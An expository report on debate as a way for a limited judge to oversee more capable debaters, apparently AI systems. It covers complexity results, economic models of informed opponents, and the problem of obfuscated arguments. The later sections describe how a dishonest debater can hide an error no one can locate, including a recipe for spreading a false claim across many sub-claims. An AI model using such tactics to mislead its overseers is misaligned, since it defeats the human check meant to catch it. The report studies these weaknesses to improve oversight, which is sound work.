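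For some computations, a judge who can toss coins doesn't need Bob, at least in theory. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE by questioning a single speaker with unlimited computing power (IP = PSPACE). *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why Bob is still useful. Shamir's result applies to computations with an exact mathematical description, and it fails in general when a computation can query an oracle, such as human judgement or the web. The debate theorem still holds in that case. The difficulty with a single speaker is much the same as with Alice's drawer. If a result depends on all 1,000 oracle answers being right, the judge has to check every answer, whereas Bob can point to the wrong one.

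Chen and colleagues also show that a single speaker is enough in some cases where the judge can question an oracle. One such case is a computation whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The judge then needs on the order of 1/ε oracle questions, at least against a speaker with limited computing power.

### Cross-examination

Bisection still requires the judge to read every intermediate state that Alice gives. A running total is short, but the state of a simulated weather system might consist of billions of numbers. Cross-examination avoids this. Alice writes out the whole transcript of the computation, and Bob then names one line. The judge reads that line and the earlier lines it relies on, and checks whether it follows from them. If it does, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

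This works because a wrong conclusion from correct input must contain a faulty step. Let y₁, …, y_T be the correct transcript and a₁, …, a_T be Alice's. If her conclusion is wrong, the transcripts differ in at least the last line. Let t be the first line where they differ. Alice's earlier lines are all correct, so applying the rule to the ones that line t relies on gives yₜ. Alice wrote something else, so her step at line t does not follow. Bob can find this line by doing the computation himself and comparing the two transcripts line by line.

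The proof holds only if the input is correct. If somebody forged payment 250 in the ledger, Alice could add up every line correctly and still get a total that doesn't match what the club really spent. Bob would have no faulty step to name, even if he knew about the forgery.

Bob must also name the faulty step itself, not one of the false totals that follow from it. Suppose Alice's only bad addition is at line 300. If Bob names line 301, the judge adds the payment to Alice's false total for line 300, gets exactly what she wrote at line 301, and accepts her claim. Bob loses even though the total at line 301 is false. If he chose at random among the 701 false totals, he would have a 1 in 701 chance of winning.

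A true value can also come from a faulty step. Suppose a bad addition at line 300 takes $500 off the total and another at line 700 puts it back. The totals from line 300 to line 699 are false, but the total at line 700 is true, and so is Alice's conclusion. Bob can still win by naming either line 300 or line 700. This refutes Alice's argument without showing that her conclusion is wrong. A careless Alice with a true claim can therefore lose. Completeness still holds, because it guarantees a win only to an honest Alice who writes a correct transcript.

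Alice must also fix her transcript before she hears which line Bob disputes. If she could supply totals on request instead, she could respond to a challenge to line 300 by giving a false total for line 299 that made line 300 look right, yet give the true total for line 299 if Bob challenged that line. The judge would see a correct addition whichever line he chose.

A written transcript prevents this, and so does questioning several copies of Alice that cannot communicate. A copy asked for the total at line 299 isn't told whether the dispute is about line 299 or line 300, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest creating such copies by querying the same language model again with the earlier messages removed. With separate copies, nobody has to write out the whole transcript, so it can be exponentially long. If the debaters have unlimited computing power,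 this extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which contains the questions whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that can be checked in exponential time.

### Honest debaters with limited time

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined a debate as *doubly-efficient* if both the honest debater and the judge run efficiently. The honest debater's time must grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, while the liar's time is unlimited. The judge's time must grow at most in proportion to the length of the input and of a single oracle question, and the number of oracle questions should ideally stay constant. If a protocol meets this standard, telling the truth takes only moderate effort, and no amount of extra effort helps the liar.

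Their simplest theorems cover deterministic computations with an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. Let T be the number of steps in the computation, S the amount of memory it uses, and l the length of a question to the oracle. O(·) means "at most a fixed multiple of".

| Procedure | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
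| Bisection | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |

In both cases the honest side always wins. Alice needs to run the computation only once. In bisection, Bob runs both halves of the disputed stretch in each round, for a total of T + T/2 + T/4 + …, which is less than 2T steps. The factor of log T comes from tracking a position in the machine's memory at each step.

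How much cross-examination reduces the judge's work depends on how much memory the computation uses. Suppose a computation takes about a million steps, uses 100,000 bits of memory, and asks the oracle 1,000-bit questions. In bisection, the judge reads 20 states of 100,000 bits each, which is about two million units of work, ignoring constant factors. Cross-examination cuts this to about 20,000.

The judge asks the oracle at most one question in either procedure, because the debate ends at a single step. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with 1,000 passages and argues that a lawyer would approve of each one, with a line in its transcript for each predicted verdict. If Bob disputes the verdict on passage 612, the judge shows that passage to a real lawyer. A contract ten times as long would still need at most one human judgement. In the training scheme that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe,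 developers need these judgements only during training. Once the system is in use, they trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't point out a flaw. The guarantee assumes that the lawyer's answer is right and that the honest debater can predict it.

Another theorem covers cases where Alice must come up with the solution as well as defend it. For example, she might propose a plan and then debate whether it passes an agreed checking procedure. The debate needs essentially the same resources as ordinary cross-examination, but T now counts only the steps needed to check the plan. The theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has a good plan, so it puts no bound on the work of finding one. Bob has an easier job, because if no plan can pass the check, he only has to run the check on whatever Alice proposes and find the step she misreports.

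Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The deterministic theorems don't need equal ability, since the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited time. Similarly, in *Refereed delegation of computation*, a paper from outside AI safety, a client with little computing power gives a computation to several servers and needs only one of them to be honest to be sure of getting the right answer.

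The more demanding requirement is that the honest debater can carry out the whole computation, which excludes arguments whose error Bob cannot feasibly find. A person must also be able, in principle, to check the transcript by reading all of it. The theorems prove only that a winning honest strategy exists, not that training will produce a debater who uses it.

### How many bits the judge reads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work more finely. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits, from the input and the debate combined, that a judge must read to be sure of deciding it correctly when the honest side plays well. The debaters have unlimited computing power and can write as much as they like.

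Their main procedure is cross-examination of a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one by a fixed rule, such as AND or OR. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge needs to read at most

log₂(size) + 3

bits, where the size is the number of gates. In a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, Bob needs 20 bits to name one gate. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs, which makes 23 bits in total. There is no need to read Alice's final answer separately, because Bob can name the output gate if its value contradicts her claim.

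In a circuit, everyone knows in advance which two values each gate uses. In the 2023 protocol, Bob names the disputed line and also lists the earlier lines it relies on. The judge therefore needs a way to know that the list is right. Otherwise, a dishonest Bob could make a correct step look faulty by sending the judge to the wrong lines.

For a shallow circuit, the debaters can do slightly better by working back from the output. At a disputed AND gate, the debater who claims that the output is 0 must point to an input that is 0. At a disputed OR gate, the debater who claims that the output is 1 must point to an input that is 1. Eventually they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge reads. The judge reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. This method works poorly for deep circuits. With a million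 gates and a depth of 1,000, it could take 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

No protocol can do much better than cross-examination when the answer depends on every bit of a large input. A judge who reads 20 bits one at a time, using each bit to decide where to look next, has 1 possible first place to look, 2 possible second places, 4 possible third places, and so on, for a total of at most 2²⁰ − 1 places over all possible debates. If the input has 2²⁰ bits, there is at least one bit the judge would never read, so changing that bit could not change the verdict.

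Suppose the question is whether an input of 2²⁰ bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any bit changes the answer, so the judge must read at least 21 bits. A circuit of 2²⁰ − 1 gates can compute the answer if each gate outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, so with cross-examination the judge needs to read at most 23 bits. The minimum is therefore 21, 22 or 23.

Letting the judge toss coins doesn't help much either. A judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits if the answer depends on all n input bits. The proof uses two inputs that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. Alice argues as she honestly would for one input, while Bob argues as he honestly would for the other. The resulting debate could have taken place over either input, so a judge who doesn't read the bit where they differ can't tell which answer is right.

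This result is compatible with an older one that seems to contradict it. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a judge who tosses a logarithmic number of coins can settle any question in PSPACE by reading a *constant* number of bits of the debate. Their judge may accept a false claim with probability up to one half, which repetition can reduce. The results don't conflict because this judge can read the whole input, and only bits of the debate count towards the limit.

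The 1995 method makes random checks more effective by requiring debaters to write their statements in a code in which any two different messages differ in many places. A judge who reads a few random places then has a good chance of catching an error. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* later reduced the length of such debates to nearly the size of the circuit that defines the original debate. But the 1995 method builds on the PCP theorem, a result about proofs that a judge can check by reading a few random bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this theorem is false in general for computations that can consult an oracle, so the method doesn't carry over directly to debates that depend on human judgement.

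### Which questions take only a logarithmic number of bits

The central theorem of the 2026 paper is an exact equivalence:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

Here DQC(f) is the debate query complexity of the question f, and n is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with an added advice string of polynomial length, which the machine receives and which may depend on the length of the input but not on its content.

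To show that every question in this class needs only a logarithmic number of bits, the proof starts from an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge. That judge might have to read the whole debate and do a long calculation to decide who won. So after the original debate, Alice writes out every step of that calculation, and Bob names one he disputes. If the calculation would have needed a billion gates, the new judge reads at most 33 bits.

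For the other direction, suppose the judge reads at most a·log₂ n bits for some fixed number a. Across all possible debates, the judge could then look at no more than nᵃ places. The debaters can skip every round the judge would never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial length can record what the judge does after reading each possible sequence of bits. With this table as the advice string, an ordinary debate can settle the question.

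The paper's closing remark that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, is less precise than its theorems. Twenty is the minimum for a question that depends on all million bits, while the upper limit rises with the size of the circuit. For a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates, the upper limit is 63 bits, and questions outside PSPACE/poly need more queries than any fixed multiple of log n.

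Bits read are also a poor measure of human effort. Of the 23 bits in the million-gate example, 20 only give the location of the disputed step, and a person who saw that line highlighted on a screen would hardly notice them. The judge's main work is checking one step, however long the transcript is. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit to the address, so Alice can break a difficult step into many easy ones while adding almost no work for the judge. The debaters do more work, because Alice has to write all the extra steps and Bob has to check them.

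Some steps take a lot of work to check even on their own. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the example of an AI system that reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and the oracle decides whether a study has one. The answer takes up one bit of the transcript, but a specialist might need a day with the study to give it. The judge may also have to understand terms that Alice defined hundreds of lines earlier, and the bit count doesn't include those definitions if they are not among the lines the step formally relies on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how questions about human values affect the judge's total workload.

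## What an informed opponent adds to the one-fact model

Bob could not check Alice's receipts because he had no key to the drawer. Suppose the club now gives him one, and he reads all 1,000 receipts before the hearing. The judge still has time to look at only one, but now follows the order of moves used in cross-examination. Alice first states the amount on every receipt. If the amounts add up to more than the limit, the judge rejects her claim. Otherwise Bob picks a receipt, and the judge looks at it and accepts the claim only if the amount on it matches the one Alice gave.

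If Alice overspent, at least one of her amounts must be false. Bob knows which one and names that receipt, so she loses. If she stayed within the limit and states the true amounts, she wins whichever receipt Bob names. Bob therefore always exposes a single bad receipt, which went undetected 99.9 percent of the time without him.

### A judge who makes no mistakes

The same argument works for every problem in the one-fact model. The general proof below is this report's own, but it extends an example from Glazer and Rubinstein (2001).

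As before, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the true facts, A contains the justified types and R contains the rest. Alice reports a full list a = (a₁, …, aₙ). If her list is in R, the judge rejects. If it is in A, Bob names a position k. The judge then reads xₖ and accepts exactly when xₖ = aₖ.

- Suppose x is in A. Alice reports a = x, every fact matches, and the judge accepts whatever Bob names.
- Suppose x is in R. If Alice reports a list in R, the judge rejects at once. If she reports a list in A, it cannot be the true one, so aₖ differs from xₖ for at least one k. Bob names that k and the judge rejects.

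The chance of a mistake, μₓ, is therefore zero for every type, so the overall mistake probability Σ pₓμₓ is also zero, whatever the prior probabilities pₓ. The proof holds for any number of facts and for any set of combinations that justify the request. The judge doesn't need to know any probabilities or to randomize.

This doesn't contradict the L-principle, whose proof assumes a single speaker. Suppose Alice claims that two laboratories both got a reading of 7. If only she speaks, the judge hears the same words whether the true readings are 7 and 7, 7 and 3, or 2 and 7, so the probability of phoning the first laboratory must be the same in all three cases, and likewise for the second. Bob, the informed opponent, makes the choice depend on the truth by naming the second laboratory if the readings are 7 and 3, and the first if they are 2 and 7. With ten possible readings, the lowest achievable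 mistake probability falls from 10 percent to zero. Bob also helps when a request is justified only if every fact is good. Carroll and Egorov showed that, for such requests, a judge with one check cannot learn everything from a lone speaker.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, the judge wants to side with whichever debater has the majority of five facts in their favor. Alice lists three facts that she says favor her, and Bob wins if and only if he shows that one of them favors him. They called this debate "mistake-free" but set it aside because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments work. Alice can leave out the other two facts because, in general, she needs to report only enough facts to justify the request whatever the others turn out to be. She can prove that most of 1,001 experts support a proposal by naming 501 who do, but to prove that the club kept within its spending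 limit, she has to report every receipt, because any she left out might be large.

An opponent would be much less useful if the judge could check nothing. Vaccari (2023) studied two speakers with opposed aims who lose something by lying but whose reports nobody verifies. When their reports conflict, the judge knows that at least one is false, but cannot always learn the truth.

### What the result depends on

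Alice's report has to be complete and fixed before Bob picks a laboratory. Suppose she says only that the two laboratories agree, without giving the reading. If the readings are 7 and 3, Bob can send the judge to either laboratory, but either reading is consistent with her claim. If the judge learns only the reading at the laboratory Bob picks, the best rule is to accept on one particular value, such as 7, and reject on all others. This rule accepts only the pair (7, 7) and wrongly rejects the other nine matching pairs, so Bob's help reduces the number of mistakes only from ten to nine. Letting Alice give the reading after hearing Bob's choice would be even worse, since she could always make it match.

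Alice also has to get every detail right. A treasurer who spent far less than the limit will lose if she misreads a $45 receipt as $40 and Bob names it. If the judge instead corrected that one amount and accepted whenever the new total was within the limit, a dishonest treasurer could exploit the leniency. Suppose the limit is $100,000 and the club spent $100,300. Alice could understate four receipts by $100 each and claim a total of $99,900. Correcting any one of them would bring the total to exactly $100,000, so the judge would still accept.

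Bob needs access to the facts. If he has never seen inside the drawer, he can only guess, and a bad receipt goes undetected 99.9 percent of the time, as it did without him. Suppose he has seen 500 of the 1,000 receipts, and the bad one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. If he has seen the bad one, he names it. Otherwise he guesses among the 500 he hasn't seen. He catches it 50.1 percent of the time. But if Alice knows which receipts he has seen, she will falsify one of the others, and his chance of catching her drops to 1 in 500.

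If the judge can open the drawer, Bob only needs to know what is in it. Otherwise, someone has to produce the evidence. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2021), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, classify lies by whether someone other than the liar, only the liar, or nobody could refute them. In their example, a government consults a construction firm and an environmental group about a project. Both know that the environmental threat is medium. The firm would like to claim that it is low, and only the firm has the evidence that would refute this. The group would like to claim that it is high, which nobody has evidence against. In both cases, the opponent knows the claim is false but has no evidence to show the government.

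Banerjee and colleagues design a system of fines that removes the incentive to tell any of these lies. Part of the system fines a party for a claim if someone fails to produce the evidence that would exist if the claim were true. However, their main result assumes that each party can present all its evidence at once, and a judge with time for only one item could not examine it all.

Access is much less of a problem with computed steps such as Alice's running totals, because anyone can recompute them from the public ledger. The judge could appoint any competent stranger as Bob, and Alice cannot hide her error in a line that he isn't allowed to see. Bob must still be able to do enough work to find the faulty step.

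Bob must also want to win. If Alice bribes him, he can name a receipt that he knows is genuine. The judge will find that it matches, accept the claim, and never see the bad receipt. This is slightly worse than drawing a receipt at random, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the bad one. If acceptance is worth G to Alice and winning is worth a smaller amount W to Bob, both of them gain from any bribe between W and G. The judge can prevent this by offering Bob a reward larger than G for exposing a false receipt. A large reward doesn't put an honest Alice at risk, because Bob cannot beat a true report.

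Research on expert advice also finds that opposed interests matter. According to the survey *Learning from Experts* (2008), a decision-maker always gains something from consulting two experts with opposed biases. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) considers two experts who want the same thing. The decision-maker can detect a lie when their reports disagree, but benefits from this only in situations where the experts benefit too.

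Finally, the check has to be reliable. Suppose the judge misses a false value with probability e and wrongly rejects a true one with probability f. If a fraction δ of requests are justified, the mistake probability becomes (1 − δ)e + δf. This doesn't grow with the number of facts. But the debaters choose which fact the judge checks, so the error rates that matter are those for the facts that are hardest to check. If ten of the 1,000 receipts are too faded to read, a judge who picks one at random will rarely pick a faded one. But a dishonest Alice will put her false amount on a faded receipt, and if Alice is honest, Bob will challenge her on a faded one.

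*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for such errors when a person checks the claims of a single AI model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be supplied for each application.

### Why the 2001 debates still produce mistakes

The main debates in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 paper also have two fully informed opponents, yet even the best of these debates sometimes leads the judge to the wrong answer. The judge again wants to side with the debater who has the majority of five facts. Each fact is equally likely to favor Alice or Bob, so there are 32 equally likely cases. A debater can only show facts that favor their own side. They cannot lie, concede a fact, or say anything about facts they haven't shown. The judge has time for two facts in total.

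Glazer and Rubinstein's later article, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, explains the ban on lying by treating an argument as hard evidence. In court, for example, a party has to bring a witness. Doing so takes time, which is also why the judge can hear only a few arguments.

The 2001 paper compares three formats and finds the smallest number of mistakes that any rule can achieve in each.

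| Format | Fewest mistakes in 32 cases | Mistake probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alice shows two facts and Bob says nothing | 4 | 12.5% |
| Alice and Bob each show one fact at the same time | 5 | 15.6% |
| Alice shows one fact, then Bob replies with one | 3 | 9.4% |

The one-speaker format is the five-experts problem again, with the same best rule.

One of the best rules for the simultaneous format arranges the five facts in a circle and lets Bob win only if his fact is next to Alice's. Suppose facts 1 and 2 favor Alice and the rest favor Bob. Bob can beat fact 1 with fact 5 and fact 2 with fact 3, but he has to choose before he knows which one she will show. The result is effectively a coin toss, even though Bob should win. This happens in ten of the 32 cases, so the rule makes five mistakes on average.

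When Bob speaks second, he no longer has to guess. One of the best rules for this format is:

| Alice's opening | Replies that win for Bob | Facts Alice needs to win with this opening |
|---|---|---|
| fact 1 | fact 2 | 1 and 2 |
| fact 2 | fact 3 or fact 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| fact 3 | fact 4 | 3 and 4 |
| fact 4 | fact 2 or fact 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| fact 5 | fact 1 or fact 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

Alice wins by showing a fact if every fact that Bob could use to defeat it also favors her, because he then can't use any of them. This rule gives the wrong result in three cases. Alice wrongly wins if only facts 1 and 2 favor her, or only facts 3 and 4. She wrongly loses if facts 1, 3 and 5 favor her, because Bob has a winning reply to each.

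No rule for this format makes fewer than three mistakes. For each fact Alice might show first, call the facts she needs in order to win with that opening a winning set. There are at most five of these sets. If one contains only a single fact, Alice wrongly wins in at least five cases. A set of two facts produces one wrong win, when she has exactly those two, and lets her win in three of the ten cases where she has exactly three facts. A set of three lets her win in only one of those ten cases. With two sets of two and three sets of three, she can therefore win in at most 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 of the ten, which leaves at least one wrong loss in addition to the two wrong wins. With fewer sets of two, she wrongly loses more often, and with more of them, she wrongly wins at least three times.

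Showing the judge more facts would help, and so would letting the debaters say more. In the mistake-free debate, Alice makes a claim about three facts and the judge sees only one. In the 2001 formats, the judge sees two facts, but Alice never makes a claim that Bob could show to be false.

Glazer and Rubinstein also found that the mistakes disappear if Alice may concede a fact, even though she still cannot lie. The five facts are again in a circle. If Alice shows a fact, Bob must reply with one of the next two. If she concedes one, he must reply with the fact just before it or one of the two just after it. Suppose facts 1, 3 and 4 favor Alice. She concedes fact 2, and Bob needs fact 1, 3 or 4, none of which he has. Alice can win with any three facts, either by showing one or by conceding one, but she can never win with only two.

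Debaters who can only show facts can still do well if one side has far more evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have been followed by higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 supporting examples and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more and can hear only four from each. Since both can produce four, the politician can't tell from the number shown who has more.

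The politician can instead randomly choose some sets of four examples in advance and favor an economist who presents one of them. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets, compared with 70 for the other. If the politician chooses each set with a probability of about 0.45 percent, the first economist will have about 162 of the chosen sets available on average, while the second will usually have none. If both present a chosen set, a random table drawn up in advance decides the winner, and the economist with more sets can nearly always find one that wins. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this kind picks the right economist more than 99.99 percent of the time.

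That rule requires each economist to know what the other could present. If they don't, the politician can rank all the possible presentations at random and choose whoever offers the higher-ranked one. In this example, the average chance of error is then 70/36,030, or about 0.2 percent. These methods rely on a large imbalance in the evidence, whereas the mistake-free debate gets the right answer even if the facts are split three to two. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that, for debates of their kind in general, deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP.

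### Why a reply's strength depends on what it answers

In the best rule for sequential debate shown above, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 beats the other. If one debater opens with either fact and the opponent replies with the other, the opener wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has such a pair, though this seems inconsistent when all five facts carry equal weight and are independent of one another. An optimal rule has at least two openings with only one winning reply, and the others have at most two each, for a total of at most eight winning replies. There are ten pairs of facts, so in at least two pairs neither fact beats the other.

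The judge can learn from Bob's reply about the facts he didn't show. Suppose Alice shows fact 1 and Bob replies with fact 3. If fact 2 had favored Bob, he would have shown it and won, so the judge can infer that it favors Alice. Two facts now favor Alice and one favors Bob, so she needs only one of the remaining two for a majority. The chance that at least one of them favors her is 75 percent.

If Bob does reply with fact 2, the judge can also infer that Alice had no fact he couldn't answer, because she would have opened with it. Only five cases fit both this inference and the two facts shown, and Alice has a majority in just one of them. Fact 2 is therefore a much stronger reply to fact 1 than fact 3 is, even though each is only one fact in Bob's favor.

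Glazer and Rubinstein found some evidence that people reason in a similar way. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it had declined in Bangkok. The students had equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City but could cite only one of these cities. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When a different group of 62 had to answer evidence about Amsterdam, 78 percent chose Brussels.

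Students might reasonably have thought that neighboring cities have similar school systems, so another question used television schedules. The opponent cites an expert's report that channel A was better on Tuesday, and the student can reply with a report favoring channel B on either Wednesday or Thursday. About 69 percent of 58 students preferred Wednesday. In their later article, Glazer and Rubinstein describe a similar question about a band. After a friend praises the musician on the far left, 66 percent of students would criticize the musician next to him rather than the fourth from the left. Criticizing the fourth would suggest that the nearer musicians were good. These were small, informal surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein called for more experiments.

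The philosopher Paul Grice explained that people read more into a remark than its literal meaning because they assume the speaker is cooperating. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that this assumption makes no sense in a debate, where a speaker may be trying to mislead the listener. The judge can still draw conclusions from what debaters leave out, because a debater who wants to win would have used a better argument if they had one. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) discusses a related effect with a single speaker. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, with only circumstantial evidence, a juror may become more inclined to think the defendant is innocent.

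Real debates are unlikely to use the best rule, because it is hard to put into words. If the five facts concern people standing in a line, a natural rule is that Bob must reply with a neighbor of the person Alice mentioned. That rule makes five mistakes. If the facts instead concern three men and two women, and the debaters can refer only to "a man" or "a woman", the best rule available makes seven. A rule under which Alice speaks alone and must present two facts about men or two about women makes only four. So when the judge has to use a simple rule, an opponent's reply can help less than a second fact from Alice.

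### How little the rivals need to prove

Judges often cannot check facts themselves and must rely on what the parties can prove. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies how much proof a judge needs when several informed speakers address the judge in turn. Lipman and Seppi looked for rules that always lead the judge to the truth, even if the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the judge knows only that the speakers want conflicting decisions, "surprisingly little provability" is enough, because at least one speaker has a reason to correct the judge whenever the judge is about to draw a false conclusion. Their earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), gives trials, lobbying and contests for control of companies as examples.

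In Glazer and Rubinstein's summary of this result, the judge believes one particular party unless someone refutes that party's claim. Refuting a detailed claim usually takes much less evidence than proving the truth. Bob can refute Alice's list with a single receipt that doesn't match, but he would have to produce all 1,000 receipts to prove what the club really spent.

Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, point out that the 1995 results assume all speakers can prove the same things, which excludes a drawer that only Alice can open. The results also mostly assume each speaker talks only once. Some false claims are hard to refute directly. In an example that Ben-Porath and Lipman take from the earlier paper, a person who can play the piano can prove it by playing, but a person who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could also make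 random noises. If Alice falsely says she can play, Bob may know she is lying but has no evidence to show.

Ben-Porath and Lipman solve this by letting Bob challenge Alice to prove her claim. The fine, F, is larger than the value of the decision to either party. If Bob challenges her, Alice pays F, plus a small extra amount if she doesn't play. Bob receives F if she claimed she could play and then doesn't, but he pays F if she does. He therefore challenges her only when she is lying, and she has no reason to lie. Bob has to know whether she can play, but he needs no evidence of his own.

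Such a large fine also protects against bribery. Bob would want at least F to keep quiet about a lie, which is more than Alice could gain from telling it. Forged evidence isn't a serious problem either, because a proof saves Alice only the small extra amount, and she won't forge one if forging costs more than that. In the one-check debate, by contrast, a forged receipt could win her the whole claim.

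No system of challenges can distinguish two situations in which everyone has the same preferences and the same evidence. If Alice has burned the only receipt for a payment and nobody else has a record of it, nothing she or Bob can prove distinguishes this from a year in which the club never made the payment. Ben-Porath and Lipman also assume that every party knows the true situation from the start. That is reasonable for two people who have read the same 1,000 receipts, but after reading a long argument, both may be unable to tell whether it is correct.

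## When nobody can find the faulty step

Once Bob had a key to Alice's drawer, he could find a false receipt by reading, but finding a bad line in the ledger took up to 1,000 additions. The economic models don't include this kind of work. When the disputed items are computed steps, finding the error can take more computation than anyone can do, even if all the input is public and both debaters are sure there is an error. Li and colleagues point out that finding the flawed sub-claims in an argument may take far more computation than creating them did.

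In a debate, Alice also writes the sub-claims herself, so she can split an easy question into parts that are too hard for either debater. Glazer and Rubinstein's model rules this out because it fixes the list of aspects before anyone speaks, so the speaker can misstate an aspect but not choose the list.

### A composite number that passes for prime

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two randomly chosen primes, each with more than 300 digits. A quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test tells both debaters that x is not prime. It doesn't tell them the factors, though, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. The RSA encryption system depends on this. The debate might go as follows:

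1. Alice claims that x is prime.
2. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x.
3. Bob has to name an interval. He knows that at least one of her ten claims is false, but not which.
4. Alice divides the interval he names into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. They continue until a single number is left.
5. The judge divides x by that number. Unless Bob has landed on a factor, there is a remainder and Alice wins.

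In the prime-counting debate, Bob could identify a false half by working out the true counts, but here, reliably identifying a false interval would amount to factoring x. If both prime factors of x have 1,024 bits, about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ numbers have the right length and only two of them divide x, so guessing has almost no chance of success.

Alice's case is an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can feasibly locate. Unlike a treasurer who knows which receipt she misstated, Alice doesn't know where her error is. This doesn't put her at a disadvantage, because the rules require only Bob to point to the error.

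Bob might do better to show the judge the Miller–Rabin test. Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 post *Debate update* considers a similar dispute over RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number. The honest debater presents a test showing that the number has factors, along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater can reply only that one of these two claims must be wrong. But the dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the proof is wrong and nobody can tell which. Any statement the judge checks is always true if it comes from the honest argument and almost always true if it comes from the dishonest one.

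Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a real debate. The judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find an error in the proof means more than failing to find one that requires factoring. They were more worried about arguments where the judge has no such clue.

They also give a recipe for hiding an error in pure logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "A implies F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. She can split "A implies F" in the same way. Each round doubles the number of statements but leaves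 exactly one false, so after ten rounds only one of 1,024 statements is false.

### How the problem arose in physics debates

The recipe came from experience with human debaters. In 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for rules that would lead a judge with no expertise to side with an honest expert. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the debates. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes.

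In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team then required debaters to support each claim with a few shorter ones, and limited each new round to one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting ambiguity. For example, they might use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one round and the ice with its air bubble in another. To counter this, the team cross-examined separate copies of a debater.

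Errors that nobody could find remained a problem. In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction both streams must travel equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could argue from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, that one stream would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

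Barnes and colleagues also illustrate the mechanism with a counting problem. Suppose the debaters can count exactly within small intervals but can only estimate the counts for large ones. They know the true total for one very large interval, and Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. Each time she splits the interval, she divides the excess evenly between the halves, so that neither count looks suspicious compared with the estimates. Bob has to pick a half at random, which on average halves the excess in the interval they are disputing. After ten rounds, that excess averages 8/1,024, or less than 0.01. Alice's count for the final interval is therefore almost certainly true, and she wins.

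By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct a hard-to-detect obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The sub-claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

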